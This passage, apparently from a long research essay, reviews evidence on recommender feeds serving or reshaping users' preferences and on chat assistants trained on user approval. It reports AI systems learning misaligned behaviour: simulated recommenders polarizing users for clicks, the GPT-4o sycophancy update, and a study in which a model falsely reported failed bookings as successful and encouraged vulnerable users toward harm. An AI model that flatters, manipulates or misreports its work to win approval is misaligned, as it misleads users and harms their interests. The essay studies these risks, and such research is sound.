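| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
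| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, and the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but felt better off for reading them, and said they would pay 19 percent more for the service. The "ideal" model got nearly a quarter fewer clicks, which the researchers describe as "somewhat fewer clicks" but which would alarm a company that sells advertising. People could choose the recommended article or one that the researchers would draw at random from the ten. Three in five people offered their "ideal" article chose the random draw.

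This is good evidence that the question a system learns from affects how people feel about its recommendations. It is weaker evidence against engagement-based ranking, because the "actual" model learned from what people said they actually wanted, not from their clicks. The researchers also picked the ten articles because people's "actual" and "ideal" ratings of them differed widely, so the effect would probably be smaller for an ordinary selection of news.

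Participants also reported the benefits themselves, immediately after reading. Each person read one article because the study required it, and nobody checked a month later whether those who read about personal finance had saved any money. An article about money sounds beneficial, so some participants may have rated how worthy it seemed rather than how much it helped them. The amounts they said they would pay were hypothetical.

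Facebook's question about interests raised engagement by 5 percent, while this question about ideals cut clicks by 23 percent. The studies differ in many ways, but the wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. People tend to watch videos that match their interests, but they often put off reading the articles they would ideally read. A company that says it has replaced engagement with surveys may have given up very little engagement, depending on what it asks.

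### Less anger, but not less hostility to the other side

The Twitter audit allows a different test, because participants said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. Milli and colleagues built each person a simulated feed from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person rated highest. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranked feed, and readers reported the same differences in their own feelings.

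Hostility between the political parties fell too, but almost entirely because the simulated feed dropped tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People therefore want some of the hostility in a ranked feed, or at least say they do, and a system that served their stated preferences perfectly would leave it in. Readers' opinions of the two parties after reading did not clearly differ between the two feeds.

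A company could reduce this hostility without overriding anyone's answers. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and the simulation broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility toward the other party fell sharply, and the feed no longer tilted toward the reader's own side. A company can also use ties from a coarse question to pursue other goals.

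The simulation had few tweets to work with, and Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen about half of them. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the pool had included more. But the simulation used each person's real answers. A working system would have to predict them, and with a correlation of about 0.2 it would lose most of the improvement.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found more interest in opposing views. They had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 arrange posts from a set of 15 into an ideal news feed. These feeds mixed left and right about as evenly as a feed that ranked the same posts by total engagement, and they put more reliable sources at the top. But each participant arranged the feed for an invented person, such as an 18-year-old "Free Thinker", and explained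 every choice to an interviewer. The researchers used invented people to reduce the pressure on participants to make their own habits look good. This may have worked, but it also changed what the study measured, because someone can think a stranger should see both sides without wanting to read both themselves.

The study can't show how common it is to have a gap between what people say and what they do, because the researchers wanted to interview people with a gap and excluded the four who didn't have one. The screening test for a gap was also easy to meet. Participants spent one minute on a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would like to see. They counted as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality source but gave that kind of source one coin or none. An even division would give each post 1.25 coins, so someone with no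 strong views who tapped on one sensational headline could qualify.

### Wording and flattering answers

Small changes to a question can change the answers. Companies at the 2024 workshop had found that users often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would anger other people. The companies also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube addressed this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

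Even questions that sound alike measure partly different things. In the comparison by Bakhshi and colleagues, people's answers about whether they intended to return correlated at 0.63 with their answers about whether videos were worth their time, and at 0.58 with their answers about whether videos matched their interests. Intention to return correlated more strongly with "worth your time" for videos about learning or home repairs, and with "matches your interests" for videos about celebrities and fashion. A company that chooses one of these questions is therefore also choosing between kinds of content.

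Companies can choose a survey question for the answers it produces. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. The change may still be a good one. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test. But if a company picks the question because it already knows which posts it wants to demote, it is no longer using the survey to find out what users want.

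People also aren't always candid about what they want, as with the Netflix viewers who asked for documentaries. A less familiar problem is that people may be reluctant to state a want at all, as two Bonsai users were. One wanted to see less about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to write that down when others had to live through it. The other disliked writing rules for an echo chamber, even though they knew their ordinary feed was already one. An algorithm that tracked them scrolling past such posts could have acted on these wants without their having to state them.

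### What silence means

Buttons such as "not interested" seem to combine the strengths of both approaches, since people press them deliberately to express a specific preference. However, most companies at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Making a control more visible or prompting people to use it can increase that share up to tenfold.

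Negative feedback can improve ranking even when people rarely give it. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. When it trained a model to predict dislikes from signals such as clicks on the small X in the corner of a post and added the predictions to its ranking, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent. But the few people who give negative feedback may not resemble everyone else, and some of them are trying to affect other people's feeds. Some companies limit the influence of reports and blocks because organized groups use them against opponents.

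An internal Meta document from 2021, which later became evidence in a court case, shows how little can be inferred about what users want when they leave a setting unchanged. When users had to opt in to hiding the number of likes on posts, 0.72 percent did. When the company hid the numbers by default and let users opt out, 35 percent left them hidden.

If the two groups of users were alike, these figures divide people roughly into three. Less than 1 percent wanted to hide the numbers enough to change the setting, and 65 percent wanted to see them enough to change it back. For the remaining third or so, the company's default determined whether the numbers were visible. These users may not have noticed, not have cared, or have cared too little to look for the setting.

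This is a serious problem for revealed preference. Under the first default, a company that trusts behavior would conclude that 1 percent of users don't want to see like counts. Under the second, it would conclude that 35 percent don't, from equally accurate records. The same problem applies to ranking. By one estimate, between 1 and 10 percent of Twitter's users opted out of its algorithmic feed, but that feed was the default, so this doesn't show that over 90 percent preferred it.

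Defaults also distort stated preferences, because people state some of them through controls. A system that learns from a "not interested" button treats everyone who doesn't press it as satisfied. Surveys reduce this problem by asking people directly, but skipping the survey is also a default, and most people skip it. The third of users who keep whichever setting they find have little preference for either their behavior or their answers to reveal, so the company has to decide for them.

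The 65 percent show that many people will use a control when a change bothers them enough, so low use of a control is some evidence that few people feel strongly about what it controls.

### When to trust clicks, and when to trust answers

Behavior is the better guide when people can judge an item quickly, have little reason to regret it, and would struggle to describe what they like, as with music and jokes. One Bonsai user found it very hard to describe a feed "personalized to my specific humor", but an algorithm would have learned a lot from a few hundred laughs. Behavior is also better when people are embarrassed to admit a harmless preference, such as when a man says he likes opera but plays 1980s pop in the car.

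People's answers are a better guide than their behavior when what attracts their attention differs from what they are glad to have seen. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The companies at the workshop found the conflict between engagement and quality strongest in political and health material, so asking is most worthwhile there. Asking also helps with misleading titles, because viewers answer after watching.

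When people's clicks don't match their answers about the same posts, a company can't assume the answers are right. Someone who says he wants documentaries but never finishes one may be weak-willed or flattering himself. The company could ask him again after he has watched one to the end, or let him turn on a documentary feed and see whether he keeps it on.

Even an honest answer to a well-worded question falls short of a reflective preference. Facebook asks its question while people are scrolling, and they answer in a second or two, probably in the same mood that led to their last click. The question is also about a single video, and someone can say yes to every video and still regret spending the evening watching them. Answering a language model's questions for a few minutes changed how people rated their own feeds, which suggests that they had not thought much about their first answers.

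A company could get closer to what people want on reflection by asking about whole evenings instead of single posts, and by asking the next morning. It could repeat the question on good days and bad days and give more weight to answers that stay the same. It could also look for choices that people make in advance and keep when they are free to undo them, as most participants in the phone experiment did with their time limits.

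All of this would make the shortage of answers worse. Far fewer people will review last night's viewing the next morning than will tap a button under a video. Their answers would also be harder to predict from clicks, because the company would be asking about the wants that clicking tends to miss.

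## Do recommenders change the wants they serve?

Asking people about a whole evening of use, or asking them the next morning, works as a check on a feed only if the feed didn't produce their answers. A man who has watched cryptocurrency videos every night for a year may sincerely say, on reflection, that he wants more of them. If the feed gave him that interest, his clicks and his considered answer both partly reflect the system they are used to evaluate.

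Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, made a much stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does best by changing people to be more predictable, because it can then more easily choose items they will click on. In his view, people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He said the consequences included the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

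Russell was more cautious in a podcast for the World Economic Forum. He called the available evidence "suggestive" but "not conclusive", because the companies hold the records that could settle the question, and he based the claim on mathematical models that he and his colleagues had built. He also stressed that nobody has to intend the manipulation. The algorithm has no concept of a person and represents a user only as a list of past items and whether each one was clicked.

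### Three ways a user can change

Suppose a woman watches one video about marathons in January and 40 a week by June. Her recommender may have steered her toward running. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect the most reward over many steps. A recommender trained this way might have learned that people who take up running watch more videos for the rest of the year. It would then show her running videos in January, even if she rarely clicked on them, because her extra viewing later would earn more reward.

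A short-sighted recommender, which picks whatever she is most likely to click on next, could have had the same effect by accident. She clicked on one running video, so it showed her another, and by March she had bought the shoes. It would have chosen the same videos even if they had no effect on her tastes. Or perhaps her sister talked her into entering a race, and the feed only responded to her new interest.

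The usage logs could look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Making a recommender optimize only for short-term results removes its incentive to change people, but doesn't stop it from changing them as a side effect. Nobody should want to undo the sister's influence.

X's formula, described earlier, is short-sighted in this sense because it scores each post by what the user will probably do with that post. YouTube and Meta have published work on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, though outsiders can't easily tell how much of a feed these systems control. A company can also reward long-run changes in its users without software that plans ahead. If it tries ten sets of weights and keeps the one with the best retention after six months, it may pick a set that retains users by changing them, possibly without anyone at the company knowing why it worked.

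### Forecasting how a feed will change its users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposes that companies forecast how a new ranking would change users' preferences before releasing it. The paper represents a user's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, *u* and *x*. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to the user. If a user's tastes are 0.8 for sport and 0.1 for politics, a purely political video, which has 0 for sport and 1 for politics, is worth 0.1 to them.

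Nobody can observe a user's tastes, *u*, so the researchers train a model to infer them from what users were shown and what they chose. The model estimates the user's tastes at the next step, and an assumed rule converts that estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match real choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers use it to select items for a simulated user, draw a choice from the model, add that choice to the user's history and repeat. This forecasts how tastes would drift under the new recommender without exposing real people to it.

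They name some "safe shifts" that they trust and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is "natural" change, which would ideally be how a person's tastes would develop if that person could see and take in everything available. Nobody can observe that, so they substitute the tastes a user would develop if the recommender picked items at random.

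The distance from a safe shift is

*D* = sum over time of the expected value of (*x* · *u*(actual) − *x* · *u*(safe))

where *x* is the item the user chose. If the feed has raised the man's taste for politics to 0.9, a political video is worth 0.9 to him now but only 0.1 to the person he was, so it adds 0.8 to the distance. A penalized recommender has to please the present user, the original user and the "natural" user, with equal weight on each.

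The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever the feed makes easy to satisfy. They programmed users with certain tastes to choose less randomly, which made those users more profitable to serve.

| Total value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Planning | Planning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
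| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes the user would have developed with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning system got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users toward the profitable tastes. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far. What the planning system's users ended up choosing was worth nothing when judged by their original tastes. A company that tracks engagement would see only the first row and conclude that the planning system was the best of the three.

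With the penalty, engagement is 30 percent lower than for the planning system without it, though Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight. Engagement is only 8 percent lower than for the short-sighted system, which is the fairer comparison for a company that doesn't yet use planning.

These results come entirely from simulation, and the researchers say they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The learned model also underestimated the damage. It scored the unpenalized planning system at 1.28 by users' original tastes, when the true score was −0.08, although it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

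Showing people random items is also a doubtful way to estimate how their wants would change naturally, because a random feed still depends on what people happen to post. The other standard, no change at all, would penalize a system for introducing someone to jazz. The researchers accept that nobody wants a recommender that tries to keep people as they are, and they use the two standards together because they trust neither alone.

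### A recommender that learned to polarize

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines manipulation in a way that doesn't require knowing which tastes are good. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where its choices had no effect on users' later preferences. By this test, the short-sighted system that turned the woman into a runner did not tamper with her, because it would have shown her the same videos in that world.

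In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Each post from the opposing side raises the user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75 percent. This rule draws on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own.

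Showing this user 30 left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average if the user's chance of clicking stayed the same. But suppose that showing eight right-wing posts raises the chance of a click on each of the other 22 posts to 75 percent. The eight would bring 0.8 clicks on average and the other 22 would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A system that considers only the next click would never show the first right-wing post, because the user is much less likely to click it than a left-wing post.

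The trained recommender found a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side for the second quarter, and posts the user now agreed with more strongly for the second half. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users, but left centrists alone because it couldn't change them.

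A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it alarming that training kept settling on the manipulative strategy when a safer one was almost as good. But the result also suggests that deliberate polarization added little reward. In a real feed, where moods, news and friends also affect what people click on, software would find it much harder to detect a small advantage that appears only weeks later.

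The simulation shows that a standard learning method will exploit a weakness in users if the weakness exists and exploiting it is rewarded. It can't show that real people have this weakness, because the researchers built it into the simulated users.

### What people watched on YouTube

The best-known real case is YouTube, which critics accused of leading viewers from ordinary videos to extremist ones. This could happen through a "filter bubble", which keeps showing a person more of the same, or a "rabbit hole", which shows increasingly extreme material. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) call the evidence for such effects mixed and complain that almost every paper defines them differently.

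Early research mostly supported the critics. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in pathways to extremist material. In one, viewers could get from a counter-extremism video to an extremist one in two clicks. But perhaps few people take such paths, and those who do may have been looking for extremist material.

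*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) draws on data from 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension in the second half of 2020. The extension recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them. A small group accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" ones, a broad category that included Joe Rogan's. These viewers tended to score high on hostility toward women and Black people in surveys that most of the sample had taken in 2018. They often already subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3 percent of people who subscribed to none of these channels followed a recommendation to a video from one.

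This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was radicalizing its ordinary viewers in 2020. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to show less borderline material. Chen and colleagues note that the people most open to such videos may have been radicalized before then, in which case YouTube could have partly caused the resentment measured in 2018. They also treat their figure as a lower bound, and even 3 percent of 100 million viewers is 3 million people.

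Researchers have also used automated accounts to study YouTube's recommendations. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) followed trails of recommendations and scored the videos from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). For accounts with a very right-wing history, the average score rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail. The recommendations were already far to the right at the start, so this looks more like a bubble than a rabbit hole. The bubble may also be temporary. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had accounts copy real users' histories and then switch to moderate videos, and the recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier extreme viewing.

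*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recommendations change what viewers think, which none of the evidence above measures. Its four experiments involved 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for others the split was even. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or didn't.

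The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but barely moved their opinions. The survey could detect persuasion, because the choice of first video did affect political moderates' opinions. But participants watched about five videos in a single sitting, while Russell's argument is about hundreds of small nudges a day. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

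### Turning X's ranking on and off

A longer experiment did find that a ranked feed changed people's opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American X users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the ranking off in the first group and on in the second.

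| Effect, in SD | Chronological users switched to ranked | Ranked users switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Conservative accounts among those followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |
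| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the ranking on moved opinions slightly but clearly to the right. For example, the share of people with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33 to 41 percent. Turning it off had no clear effects.

The ranked feed showed more conservative posts than the chronological one, more posts by political activists and less than half as many posts from news organizations. People who had switched to it also began to follow different accounts. The share following at least one conservative account rose from 8 to 12 percent. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. These last figures come from small subgroups, but they suggest how a ranking could keep influencing someone who has turned it off.

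Gauthier and colleagues conclude that exposure to the ranked feed has lasting effects, which would also explain why Meta's 2020 trial found no change in attitudes after removing ranking. But they didn't move anyone to the ranked feed and then back again. Their evidence that the effects last comes from long-time users of the ranked feed, who may have differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed had turned down X's default, and they may react differently to unfamiliar posts. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but this adjustment can't account for traits such as a desire for control. Moving people to the ranked feed for seven weeks and then back for another seven would test the claim directly.

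The experiment also mainly measured opinions, and people can change an opinion without changing what they want. Someone who reads new arguments about Ukraine and changes his mind may have the same values as before. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, which hides this difference. The accounts people chose to follow are better evidence that their wants changed, though the ranking may only have shown them writers they would always have liked.

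### Russell's claim as mechanism and as history

The mechanism Russell proposes is sound. If a system receives rewards over a long period, can influence its users, and receives more reward from users who have changed in a certain way, it has an incentive to change them, and with enough experience it may learn how. The simulations confirm this for simple cases. Clearer evidence comes from AI assistants, discussed below, that learned to manipulate the users who rewarded them.

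Russell's claim has little support as an account of what has happened. Extreme posts attract clicks immediately, so a system that optimized only for immediate clicks would show them even if they never changed anyone, and their presence in a feed isn't evidence that the system selects posts to change users. The results from X fit better with a side effect of ranking. Russell's argument implies that people will move toward whichever extreme makes them most predictable, but X's ranking showed more conservative content to Democrats and Republicans alike, and polarization didn't rise. For feeds to have brought back fascism, their effects would also have to be far larger than any measured so far.

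Nobody has published the most direct test, which would measure whether a feed makes its users more predictable. A company that has long kept a group of users on a chronological feed could run it by showing the same random posts to that group and to users with ranked feeds, then training a model on equal amounts of data from each. If Russell is right, the model should predict the clicks of users with ranked feeds more accurately. The company would also have to check who had left, since a feed that drives away people with unusual tastes will have more predictable users even if it changes nobody's tastes.

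### The wants before or the wants after?

Even if a feed changes people's preferences only as a side effect, it becomes unclear which preferences it should serve. Suppose a feed introduces one woman to birdwatching and another to a forum where people trade theories about secret world governments. A year later, both spend their weekends on the new interest and say they're glad they found it, though both would have called it a waste of time before. The feed did wrong by both women if their earlier preferences count, and served both well if their present ones do. Neither rule treats the two cases differently, as most people would want to.

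Going back further doesn't lead to wants that nobody has influenced, because the women's earlier tastes came from parents, school and television. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on research in psychology and economics to argue that people form preferences partly by acting, by using tools and even by answering questions about what they want. The interviews about ideal feeds described earlier may have helped form the preferences that participants reported.

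Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to judge how preferences change instead of trying to satisfy the preferences a person has at one moment. A good change should, among other things, rest on accurate beliefs, involve no manipulation and have the person's endorsement on reflection. These criteria distinguish the two women fairly well, because the birdwatcher's new interest doesn't depend on believing anything false. They work less well for changes of taste that involve no facts, such as a growing appetite for quarrels. Relying on the person's endorsement is also a problem because the feed has already changed the person who is reflecting.

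People sometimes consent in advance to a change in what they want. Someone who signs up for a course on opera hopes to come to like it, and a feed could similarly ask its users which interests they would like to develop. They would then have approved of the result beforehand. But people can only consent this way to changes they foresee, and hardly anyone opens an app expecting it to change their views on Ukraine.

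## AI assistants trained on users' approval

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude lets people say what they want and writes a new answer for each of them, whereas a feed can only pick from what other people have posted. If feeds serve people badly because the software has little information beyond their clicks, assistants should do better. Dan Shipper makes this argument in *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin*, published by Every, the media company he runs. He compares social media to a diner where the waiter brings a customer cake because he saw her looking at it, and AI to a diner where she gets the omelet she ordered.

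As Shipper says, a request carries more information than a click. But a request like "Was I wrong to miss my sister's wedding?" doesn't settle whether the answer should be frank or comforting. The company has to train the assistant to give good answers, and it judges which answers are good partly by which ones people liked.

### How approval gets into the training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers written by people or older models. The developer next uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

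Some of the reward comes from people who choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and some can come from users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Approval also matters after training, because a company may try a new version on a small share of users and check their ratings and how much they use it before releasing it to everyone.

Developers often turn the paired choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that

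chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))</sup>)

Training on approval can make a model flatter users almost every time, even if raters only mildly prefer flattery. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60 percent of the time. The flattering answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training favors the answer with the higher reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behavior. In the standard version, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e<sup>gap/β</sup>, where gap is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a model that flattered half the time before this stage will flatter about 98 percent of the time after it.

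A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, because the user has read the answer and decided to judge it. A misleading title can get a click before the user has seen the content. But people usually rate an answer right away. A man who asks whether to quit his job after a quarrel with his boss may rate the advice that day and not learn for months whether it was good. He may also judge the advice poorly, because he asked about something he didn't know.

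### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users when this didn't serve them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

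OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published on 29 April, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In a more specific account three days later, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

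The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose flattery gets 0.41 more reward from the first signal, but the frank answer gets 0.5 more from a second. The model will then flatter about 28 percent of the time. If adding new signals halves the second signal's weight, the model will flatter about 83 percent of the time, although nobody has decided to reward flattery more. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings.

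OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval that had probably helped cause it.

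OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday, 27 April. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that it would block a release over a problem of this kind even when user trials look good.

The company's written rules hadn't prevented this. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against flattering users or always agreeing with them.

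### What a model can learn from ratings

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this could go much further. They took a small model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

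In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

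The researchers then changed the setup so that only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when just 2 percent of users did, the model learned to recognize and encourage them, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in more safety training did little to stop the behavior. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

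This is the clearest case so far of software learning to influence people to earn a reward, as Russell suspected feeds do. But it is artificial, because the vulnerable users came with descriptions that marked them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and vulnerability is harder to identify in real people. The model was also small and is now more than two years old.

Some evidence suggests that real users reward such behavior too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude that could weaken people's control over their own beliefs or choices in ways they would regret. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this were a small minority, but they got thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation. Training on those ratings without correction would encourage more such conversations. The paper also allows for a more positive interpretation, that many people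 really do want to hand over some decisions.

But most sycophancy probably doesn't come from ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the models had at least 92 percent of their later sycophancy score before training on preferences began. That training raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, OLMo 3, became much more likely to echo users' opinions after it had learned from example answers. Its score rose from 80 to 94 percent, but most of the rise came after the preference stage, when training rewarded answers that a computer could check.

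Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' tastes. This fits the three models they tested, which are all small and learned from prepared sets of comparisons rather than from ratings by millions of users. Human approval may also have influenced the models at an earlier stage than the method can detect. If an older model that learned to please its raters wrote some of the example answers, a new model can learn the same habit from those answers.

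### Do people prefer the flattering answer?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often assistants side with the user and how this affects people. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on personal questions, some from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had decided the writer was at fault, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. On questions about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action in 47 percent of the answers that took a clear position.

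The headline result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average gap across the three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47). If so, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87 percent of ordinary requests for advice, compared with 39 percent for people.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read an answer that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

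| Effect of a supportive answer, compared with a critical one | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a critical answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a supportive one. Telling people that the answer came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect.

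Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that causes harm also drives engagement, so companies have little reason to remove it. The experiments support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests, because they included no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would prefer the first, and someone who wanted a fair hearing rather than flattery might too. The study deliberately used ambiguous real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to reject the criticism. The supportive chatbot did endorse users about as often as commercial models do, so that half of the comparison is realistic.

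A larger experiment suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the AI than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had expected the AI to push participants further apart.

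This is probably because even slanted advice contains information, and people who expect some flattery can discount it. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others did. A version told to be even more sycophantic weakened the effect but didn't reverse it, and people found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice, mostly on matters where a user's pride isn't at stake. Someone deciding how to split an investment can use a fact that counts against their first idea, but someone who has just shouted at a friend may mainly want to hear that the friend deserved it. The studies also suggest that people like support only up to a point, so training on approval may stop short of the worst flattery but still produce more than is good for the user.

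### Are newer models less sycophantic?

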